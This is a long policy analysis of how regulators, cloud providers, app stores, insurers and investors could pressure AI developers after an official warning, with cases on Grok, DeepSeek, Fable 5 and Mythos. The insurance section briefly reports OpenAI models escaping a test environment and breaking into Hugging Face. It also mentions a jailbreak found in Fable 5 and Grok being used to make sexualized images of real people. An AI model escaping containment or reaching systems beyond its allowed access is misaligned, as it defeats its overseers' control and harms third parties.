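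Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support important functions. Their contracts must also let them leave if a supplier shows serious weaknesses in how it manages technology risk. A regulator that asked to see those plans after a warning could make switching much easier and a firm's threat to leave more believable.

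DORA could also apply to a developer directly, because EU authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and recommend changes to how it manages risk. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will comply. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the problem.

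Suppose EU financial firms provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $3.4 billion a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A three-month suspension would cost the company $850 million. If delaying a release reduced the chance of a suspension by 50 percentage points, it would avert an expected loss of $425 million. That is far more than any single bank could cause, and it would justify a delay of about 11 days in the earlier example.

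The power has limits as a response to a warning about a model. It covers risks to the financial firms that use a service, so it might not cover a finding that the model helps criminals attack other people. The process is also slow compared with a launch schedule. The first list of 19 critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A regulator that wanted to use this power over Claude might therefore have to start with a cloud company that sells it.

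## Cloud providers and app stores

Many customers get an AI model through another company. A business may rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon, and a phone user may install an app from Apple's or Google's store. These distributors can drop a model within hours, without a law or a court hearing, and that can cost the developer far more revenue than losing a single bank's contract. But distributors also earn money from the models, and they have seldom removed one because an official criticized it.

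### What these companies control

| What the company controls | What happens if it withdraws it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| A model's listing on a cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock | Businesses can no longer rent the model through that cloud | The developer's own service and other clouds |
| Computing capacity | The developer has fewer chips to train and run its models | Other suppliers, if they have chips to spare |
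| An app's place in a store | Nobody new can download the app there, though installed copies usually keep working | The developer's website and, on Android phones, direct installation |
| Approval of app updates | The old version stays in the store | Changes the developer makes on its own servers |
| Open-weight files, on sites such as Hugging Face | The site stops supplying new copies | Copies that people have already made |

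App stores have less control over updates to AI apps than to most software. A chatbot app mostly connects the user to a model in a data center, so the developer can make the model safer or more dangerous without sending Apple a new version.

A cloud provider hurts a developer much less by removing one model than by cutting the developer off. In the earlier example, a new model earns about $260 million a week and a four-week delay costs $1.05 billion. Suppose a quarter of those sales go through one cloud, and 60% of those customers would buy the model elsewhere if the cloud dropped it. The developer would lose $26 million a week. The removal would have to last about 40 weeks to cost as much as the delay, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

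If the cloud dropped all of the developer's models, the loss on the same assumptions would be $131 million a week, and eight weeks would be enough. Both periods would double if delaying the release reduced the chance of removal by only 50 percentage points.

Withdrawing computing capacity would be harsher still, because it would also affect customers who buy directly from the developer. If a cloud provider withdrew 30% of the developer's capacity and no other supplier had chips available, the developer could lose up to $390 million in revenue a week. But developers and cloud providers sign capacity contracts years ahead. A provider that broke one over a warning could expect a lawsuit and would lose one of its largest customers.

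After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler's app over violent posts and Amazon stopped hosting the service, all within about three days. Parler was offline for around five weeks, until it found another host. Apple let the app back that spring with stricter moderation, but the iPhone version hid posts that people could still read on Parler's website.

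### Kraakman's conditions for an effective gatekeeper

Legal scholars call a company in this position a gatekeeper, meaning a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its cooperation. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongdoing they could have stopped, such as a client's fraud in the case of an accountant. The strategy is likely to succeed under four conditions:

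1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to act.
3. They can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Releasing a model after an official warning is usually legal, so a distributor has no general duty to refuse the model. The conditions still help predict whether a distributor will act and whether its action will make any difference.

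*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies already have most of the information they need to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the customer uses. They might notice an unusually large training run from this information, but they could not tell whether the finished model helps people break into networks, which matters most here.

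App stores review each app before it goes on sale, but the app can change afterwards. Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Developers evade the ban by adding the feature in an update after review, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). An official warning can give a distributor information it lacks, if the agency explains what it found and how to check for it.

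Distributors also have weak incentives to act on warnings. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. The same is true of cloud providers and app stores. A distributor loses its share of every sale it refuses and, like a business customer, gets little of the benefit of refusing. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) recounts that American courts and legislatures exempted online platforms from most liability partly because they assumed market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily.

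The nudify apps are evidence against that theory. Wyden and two other senators cited research that found the apps widely available in the stores, with more than $100 million in revenue. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a Tech Transparency Project figure of $3.9 billion for what Apple and Google themselves earned from them. Sherman campaigns for the apps' removal and counts the chatbot Grok among them, so that total may include a lot of spending on ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

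Making distributors liable only for risks they know about could backfire by giving them a reason not to look. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses one way to avoid this "head-in-the-sand" problem in finance. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to the authorities, and those that did so in good faith would be immune from later lawsuits.

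Cloud providers and app stores also have limited power to block a model because its developer can reach customers in other ways. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no single cloud provider can keep it from customers. Apple has more control, since in most countries its store is the only ordinary way to get an app onto an iPhone. But iPhone owners can still use the same model in a browser on the developer's website.

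### Amazon and Fable 5

Amazon has conflicting interests in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Amazon had invested about $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more, and that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon also sells Claude on Bedrock alongside rival models, including its own.

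It is unclear why Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found the jailbreak. Nolan reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Amazon may have started the tests itself. The company said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Amazon does not seem to have restricted Fable 5 on its own cloud after finding the jailbreak. Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions such a step, and both describe users losing access when Anthropic shut the model down. Amazon could have quietly limited access for a few customers, but reporters who traced individual phone calls would probably have heard if Amazon had removed the model from Bedrock.

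Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers, who refuse to take part in misconduct, from whistleblowers, who report it. Amazon acted as a whistleblower. Dropping Fable 5 from Bedrock would have cost Amazon sales and left the model available everywhere else, while the government could act on every distribution channel at once.

A distributor that keeps selling a product weakens its own claim that the product is urgently dangerous. Amazon might reply that its contract did not let it remove the model immediately, or that removing one model made little sense when Jassy was worried about all the leading ones. An official who receives such a complaint should ask what the distributor has done with its own customers, and why.

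Amazon's other interests affect how much weight the complaint deserves. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group pointed out that Amazon is behind in building frontier models, so it doesn't suffer much when the leader has a setback.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes that explanation less convincing. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion at the time, so if Amazon owned a tenth of it, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1 billion on paper. Amazon would have to sell a lot more of its own models to make up for that. A complaint is usually more believable when it hurts whoever makes it, and this one put Amazon's stake at risk. However, Amazon may not have expected officials to react so strongly, in which case it did not knowingly accept the loss.

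Officials cannot determine Amazon's motives and don't need to. They can ask CAISI or another outside tester to repeat the test on Fable 5 and the leading alternatives, including Amazon's own models, instead of relying on Anthropic's comparison.

### Grok and the sexualized images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. The victims were mostly women, and some were children. On January 9, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X and xAI fixed the problem. Five days later, a coalition of 28 organizations urged Google to do the same, in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

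The senators based their case on the stores' own rules, which prohibit such images. According to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they also warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple relies on that claim to defend its control over iPhone apps, so ignoring Grok could weaken that defense.

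Neither store removed the apps. But Apple had threatened to, as it told the senators in a letter dated January 30. The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. Apple had found that both apps broke its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better moderation. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter's account of what followed:

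1. xAI submitted an updated Grok app. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
2. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
3. After more changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

In January, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of photos of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

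MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", which is probably too strong. By the day the senators wrote to Apple and Google, X already seemed to have stopped non-paying users from generating images by replying to posts, according to MacRumors' report at the time, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Paying users and anyone with the separate Grok app still had the tools.

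Governments were also acting. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's online safety regulator opened an inquiry into X, and the British government said it would outlaw nudification tools. Because Apple's guidelines apply everywhere, the country-specific blocks on image generation look more like a response to national laws than to Apple.

Apple's most distinctive contribution was to check xAI's fixes to Grok and reject two of them. xAI could not satisfy Apple with a statement, because a reviewer would check the next version. Apple therefore probably caused at least some of the later changes to Grok. Nobody has published a similar account of what Google did.

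The result was a partial improvement. In April, NBC found far fewer sexualized images than in January, but it had documented dozens of new cases over the previous month. Some users had reworded their requests. Charging for image editing also reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but the feature stayed on sale, so this was a weaker fix than making the model refuse. According to Sherman, both stores still offered Grok in December.

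An agency should not expect the same help from app stores with a warning about cyberattacks. An app reviewer can recognize a sexualized photo of a child, but usually can't tell whether a piece of code is a dangerous exploit or a routine security test. The agency would have to give the store a test to run on each new version.

### DeepSeek in the app stores

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. By the next day, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. The head of the authority could not say whether its questions had led to the removal, and it's unclear whether DeepSeek or the stores removed the app. DeepSeek told the authority that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but people who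 had already installed the app could still open it.

The app stores refused to act in the Berlin case. On May 6 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) told DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China unlawfully, meet the legal conditions for such transfers, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined the company but had no way to collect the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

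Kamp, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, instead turned to the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. On June 27 her office formally notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. They had to review the notice but did not have to agree with it, and both declined to block the app. The office said in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that it would file a complaint through the stores' appeals process and might then take the dispute to an outside settlement body.

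Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* fairly objects that this approach makes app stores judge complicated privacy disputes. Apple could compare Grok's images with its own guidelines, but Berlin was asking it to decide whether data transfers to China met European legal standards. A binding court ruling against DeepSeek would have made it much harder for the stores to refuse.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator than with Berlin's, although the South Korean regulator dealt with the company directly and did not have to persuade the app stores to overrule it. On February 15, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the regulator's advice. The app returned in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and stopped sending users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The changes concerned how the service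 handled data and did not make the model itself safer.

### DeepSeek on American clouds

American cloud companies offered DeepSeek's models while governments were banning its app. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud on January 29, 2025, and Amazon followed the next day. The bans were about data going to China, but the cloud companies ran the model on their own servers. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app.

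CAISI's September 2025 report gave both cloud providers more reason to act, because it found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models themselves. They kept adding DeepSeek models anyway, including V3.2, which came out that December.

Removing the models would have put almost no pressure on DeepSeek. Its license lets anyone host R1 or V3.2 without paying, so it earns nothing when an Amazon customer uses them. Sites that distribute the model files also have little leverage. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how such sites use license terms, access restrictions and automated moderation to deal with harmful models. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, but people already had copies.

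A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can change its own copy or add filters. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had altered DeepSeek's model to remove "harmful side effects", but did not explain how. Amazon recommends that customers use its safety filters with R1. An agency that finds a flaw in an open-weight model should therefore send the details to the companies that host it as well as to the developer. The hosts can protect their own customers even if the developer does nothing, but they cannot help with copies that people run themselves.

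## Insurers

Insurers have a better reason than distributors to act on an official warning, because an insurer may have to pay when a risky model causes harm, while a cloud provider earns money when the model sells. Insurers could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it until it fixes the model. But so far, the leading developers seem to have bought too little insurance for this to affect a release, and insurers have concentrated on limiting what they would pay to businesses that use AI.

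### Who buys which cover

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes three kinds of policy that matter for a developer:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a customer sues because a negligently built AI agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code.
- Commercial general liability insurance may pay if an agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property.
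- Cyber insurance occasionally pays if the agent created a security hole or made a data breach worse.

Large customers rarely sign with a developer that lacks general liability and cyber cover, so a developer needs some insurance just to do business.

Businesses that use the models buy general liability and cyber policies too. An accounting firm also needs professional liability cover in case a client sues over bad advice, and an employer may want cover against discrimination claims if AI screens its job applicants. Few of these policies mention AI.

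### What an insurer can do, and when

An insurer that takes a warning seriously has four options, but commercial policies usually last a year and insurers can seldom change them before they expire.

| Response | Example | When the insurer can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Double the premium | At renewal, or when selling a new policy |
| Conditions | Require a person to approve every payment an agent makes | At renewal, or mid-year if the customer agrees |
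| Exclusion | Stop covering claims that involve AI, or one model | At renewal, often after US state regulators approve the wording |
| Refusal | Decline to renew | At renewal, after giving notice; mid-year only on limited grounds, such as an unpaid premium |

Annual renewal suits fire insurance better than insurance for AI models. If CAISI publishes a warning a month after a developer renews its policy, the insurer has to wait eleven months to raise the price, by which time the model may well be obsolete. The developer can release the model on schedule, fix the problem before renewal and avoid the higher premium by showing the insurer a better model.

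An insurer has most influence in the weeks before renewal, or when the developer wants more cover than it already has.

### The retreat from AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, as Riedenstein (2025) recounts in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. WR Berkley's especially broad wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option.

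The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for much of the American industry, wrote a standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. The exclusion took effect on January 1, 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers have since filed to exclude AI, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the research, which recommends a system of independent AI verifiers that Fathom devised.

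Insurers with approval for an exclusion do not have to use it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still had policies that did not mention AI in September. Such a policy may well pay, because courts tend to favor the customer when the wording is ambiguous. Trout found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025.

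The next exclusions are aimed at autonomous agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged this, the Insurance Services Office had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Even without such an exclusion, some existing policies may not cover a break-in like this. CSIS notes that if a policy covers misuse by a "user" and defines that as an employee or contractor, a rogue agent may not count.

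A few specialists sell the coverage that other insurers are removing. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. These limits might suit a business with one important AI system, but they are very small for a frontier developer.

### How insurers responded to Mythos

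Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Financial regulators told banks to strengthen their defenses, and insurers worried about their own prices. Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon said that past claims were no longer enough to predict future attacks, and that other developers would match Mythos within months, according to Insurance Times (2026).

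Restricting Mythos also made its risks harder to insure. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers could not evaluate frontier models properly and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An official test report would help insurers evaluate these models. CAISI and the NSA may have the information, but insurers have no right to see it.

These reactions put no obvious pressure on Anthropic, which had already decided to hold Mythos back. The insurers most exposed to Mythos cover the companies that attackers might target, and they have no contract with Anthropic to reprice or cancel. An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's right to sue, but it would have to show that Anthropic was legally responsible. That would be difficult if the attacker could have used another model.

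### How much cover developers hold

A person familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy told the Financial Times that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, October 2025). Another person said the amount was much lower. Both agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it faced.

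Anthropic has already agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case with authors, and its insurance did not cover the full sum, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic is paying from its own funds.

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

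Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can pass some of the risk to outside reinsurers. Unless it does, the developer still pays for losses with its own money, and the captive's managers are unlikely to stop their owner from releasing a model.

### A higher premium against a four-week delay

The illustrative four-week delay costs a developer about $1.05 billion in revenue, or $37.5 million a day. At the same 40% margin, the developer loses $15 million of profit a day, which is the fairer figure to compare with a premium.

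Trout assumes, in a rough estimate for American property and casualty insurance as a whole, that premiums average 2–3% of cover. At 3%, a developer with $300 million of cover would pay $9 million a year. Insurers would probably charge more for a new and poorly understood risk, so the table also includes a 10% rate. The table assumes that an official warning makes the insurer double the premium and that delaying the release would avoid the whole increase.

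| Insurer's response | Cost to the developer | Delay justified, by revenue | Delay justified, by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles a 3% premium | $9 million | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubles a 10% premium | $30 million | 19 hours | 2 days |
| Refuses cover, and a claim that would have used all of it is certain | $300 million | 8 days | 20 days |

Even in the last row, the developer would not accept a four-week delay to keep its insurance. The example combines OpenAI's reported cover with a delay cost based on Anthropic's revenue, but even if the delay cost half as much, a doubled premium would be far too small to make the developer delay.

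Being refused insurance could cost the developer more than the table shows, because business customers expect proof of insurance. If every insurer refused, the developer might lose contracts worth far more than $300 million. A single refusal wouldn't have that effect, and customers who wanted the model badly enough might accept coverage from the developer's own captive insurer instead.

### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

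Insurance can make accidents more likely because a company that will not pay for the damage has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, for example by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, or paying for safety research. The answer depends on whether companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance, and whether the insurer can get them to take more.

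A common argument for compulsory insurance is that a small company can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid, so it has too little to lose. Trout thinks this matters less for the largest AI developers. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. The argument rests on other reasons why developers might take too little care:

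- They are racing for market share, which rewards speed.
- Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying.
- An AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the developer responsible would bear only part of that cost.
- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare disasters.

An insurer shares an AI developer's losses from an accident but gains much less if the developer beats its competitors, so it should be more willing than the developer to pay for caution. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not the developer's customers, since those people cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

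Ordinary insurance mostly leaves out these catastrophes. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement for developers to insure against catastrophes. It would bar them from relying on captive insurers that cover only their owner, and encourage them to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to check one another's safety.

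Under the proposal, $20 billion of cover at a 3% premium would cost $600 million a year. If a warning doubled the premium, the developer would pay an extra $600 million, more than the $420 million of profit it would lose by delaying the release four weeks. But the insurer would have to set its price before each major release. If it waited for the annual renewal, the developer could still launch first and fix the model later.

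Trout now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and without the company's funding. A mutual owned by a few developers might choose safety standards convenient for all of them, and members that want to launch quickly would have votes.

### Fire codes and cyber insurance

Advocates of insurers as private regulators often point to fire safety. Insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model building codes that state and local governments turn into law. Insurers then grade how well each community enforces the codes and charge property owners less where enforcement is better.

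AIUC is trying something similar for AI agents. It insures only companies that meet its safety standard, and outside testers check them every quarter. This might well improve the agents that businesses use, but it does not yet give anyone much influence over when a frontier model is released.

Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. Riedenstein credits insurers with making security measures such as multi-factor authentication standard. But the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had largely failed as regulators. According to CSIS's summary of their account, insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and may have helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. Both accounts could be true, since an insurer can require one useful measure and still know very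 little about its customer's security.

Fire codes and Trout's proposal both depend on insurers knowing roughly how often losses happen. Insurers mostly don't know this for AI. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most of their answers reflected opinion, not data. CSIS illustrates the problem with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to AI producing false content, but the settlement was about copyright, and another case on its list was a fraud by criminals using deepfakes. Grouping these cases together exaggerates the range of losses for any one kind of failure.

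More testing would help insurers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to examine developers' confidential information and report conclusions that insurers can rely on. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. Such exercises are much more useful for estimating the cost of a disaster than its likelihood.

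Correlated losses are harder to deal with. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will almost always receive between 70 and 130 of them and need no more than about $130 million. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of 10,000 claims at once, totaling $10 billion. The average annual loss is $100 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. Better data would not remove this risk, which is why the nuclear industry relies on a shared fund and a government backstop.

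Developers, unlike most property owners, can also operate without much insurance. Mortgage lenders normally require fire insurance, so an owner who ignores the insurer's conditions may lose the loan. Frontier developers face no similar requirement to insure against a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring explicit cover for AI risks in their own contracts with frontier developers. That would affect only developers that want the contracts, and Anthropic has shown that it can operate without Pentagon contracts.

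### How a warning can move the loss to users

Most professional and cyber policies are "claims-made", which means a claim is covered by the policy in force when somebody makes it, even if the mistake happened earlier. Insurers therefore try to stop customers from buying cover for a problem they already know about. The application form usually asks about any circumstances that could lead to a claim, and a false answer may let the insurer refuse payment or void the policy. Many policies also exclude claims arising from circumstances the customer knew about before the policy began.

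An official warning can become one of these circumstances. For example, an accounting firm might have a policy that runs from January to December, and in March CAISI might report that attackers can easily hijack the AI agent the firm uses.

1. In June, an attacker hijacks the agent and a client sues. The current policy should still pay, provided it doesn't exclude AI, because the firm did not know about the flaw in January.
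2. In December, the firm applies to renew. If it mentions the warning, the insurer may exclude claims involving the agent. If it hides the warning, the insurer may have grounds to void the new policy.
3. The following February, another attack leads to another lawsuit. This time the insurer may not have to pay.

The firm might be able to keep its cover by reporting the problem before December. Many policies let a customer report a problem before anyone has made a claim, and treat later claims from it as if they were made in the year it was reported. Insurers usually want to know who might sue and why, so a general warning about a popular model may be too vague to count as notice, and may also be too vague for the insurer to use against the firm. A warning that describes a specific flaw is more useful to the firm's security team, but it also makes it harder for the firm to say it did not know.

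A developer has a similar problem even if the warning is private. It may have to tell its insurer what the government found, which could be impossible if the findings are classified. Liability policies generally cover accidents, and an insurer could argue that harm was not accidental if the developer released the model after a specific warning. Losing coverage could make a release riskier for the developer, but by at most the amount of insurance it had.

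Customers often cannot recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says that other developers offer comparable terms. A company with 100 employees that spends $19,000 a year on one developer's models could recover at most $19,000 of a $2 million loss. If its insurer excluded the claim, the company would bear the remaining $1.98 million or so itself. The exclusion would not change what the developer owed, so it would give the developer no new reason to delay the release. The limit does not apply to copyright claims, for which the large developers compensate their customers, or to claims by third parties who never agreed to it.

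Exclusions could still pressure developers if customers stopped buying models they could not insure. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is "effectively prohibited". There is little sign so far that customers have stopped buying. Anthropic's share in Ramp's index was still growing in September, although many of the businesses that paid it may not have faced an exclusion yet.

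The breadth of an exclusion also affects how customers and developers can respond to a warning. If an insurer excluded only the model named in the warning, customers could keep their cover by switching to a safer one, and the developer could win them back by fixing the flaw. WR Berkley's wording applies to every AI model, so customers would not gain cover by switching models or by the developer making its model safer.

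## Investors

Anthropic raised about $118 billion by selling shares in November 2026, nearly 400 times the insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly holds. A frontier developer can operate with little insurance, but it needs investors because it must pay for computing capacity long before customers pay for the models. Investors who expected an official warning to cost the company money could therefore put heavy pressure on it. But they also want the company to grow, so they may worry more about a delayed release than a dangerous one.

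### How investors reach management

Investors can influence a developer's managers in five main ways:

- They can sell their shares. A lower price takes no cash from the company, but it makes the managers' own shares worth less, and the next sale of shares will raise less money.
- They can change the terms of new funding by offering less, refusing, or making part of the money depend on a condition.
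- They can use seats on the board, which appoints the chief executive and can postpone a launch.
- They can vote at shareholder meetings. Most shareholder resolutions are only advisory, and a yearly meeting is too infrequent for models that go out of date in a few months.
- They can sue the company for misleading them, or its directors for ignoring a danger.

Which of these matters most depends on the kind of company:

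| Company | Example | Strongest route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | OpenAI | Terms of the next funding round | Little pressure between rounds |
| About to list | Anthropic until November 2026 | Price and timing of the offering | Ends when the sale closes |
| Listed | Anthropic now | Share price and lawsuits | The price reacts to many things besides safety |
| Division of a group | Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory | The parent company's managers | One model barely affects the group's value |

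A company about to go public is especially sensitive because a lower share price reduces the cash it raises. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Anthropic (2026) announced when both sales closed on November 20. Each 1% off the price would have cost it about $1.2 billion. The four-week delay in the earlier example costs $420 million in profit. If the delay made a 1% price cut 50 percentage points less likely, it would save an expected $590 million, more than the lost profit. But the delay might also lower the price, because investors pay for growth.

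That influence mostly disappeared once Anthropic had the money. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months. The November sales would cover about 20 months at that rate, before fees and other expenses. A 1% fall in the shares now costs their owners around $15 billion on paper but doesn't reduce Anthropic's cash.

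Investors have much less reason to notice a single model at Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so a $1.05 billion delay would cost it about 0.25% of a year's revenue. Alphabet lost around $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. But investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the drop gave Google a reason to move faster.

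### Arrangements that protect managers

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through special shares. Together they could defeat a resolution to delay a model even if every other shareholder voted for it.

Anthropic protects its managers differently. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members hold a special class of stock but have no financial interest in the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the Trust would eventually choose most of the board, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change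 the Trust's powers. Some of the biggest investors had no votes. Court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had neither votes nor a board seat.

These arrangements make it harder for investors to demand a safer model, but also harder for them to punish managers who delay a release. Since investors are often more interested in growth than safety, protecting managers from them may do more good than harm if the managers take warnings seriously. If they don't, shareholders have few ways to overrule them.

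Listing made it easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, they normally need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which would have been worth $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. The directors would still have a strong defense if they had made an informed and reasonable decision without a personal interest in it.

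Formal protection from investor pressure can also fail. OpenAI's investors had no seats on the nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

### Investors during the Pentagon dispute

In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the California court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make raising money more expensive. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of Rao's statement. One major investor had told Rao that the Pentagon was asking several of the investor's other companies about their use of Claude. Rao feared a cycle in which losing customers would drive away investors, and looking short of capital would then drive away more customers. Anthropic had already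 raised more than $60 billion and could not train its next models without raising more.

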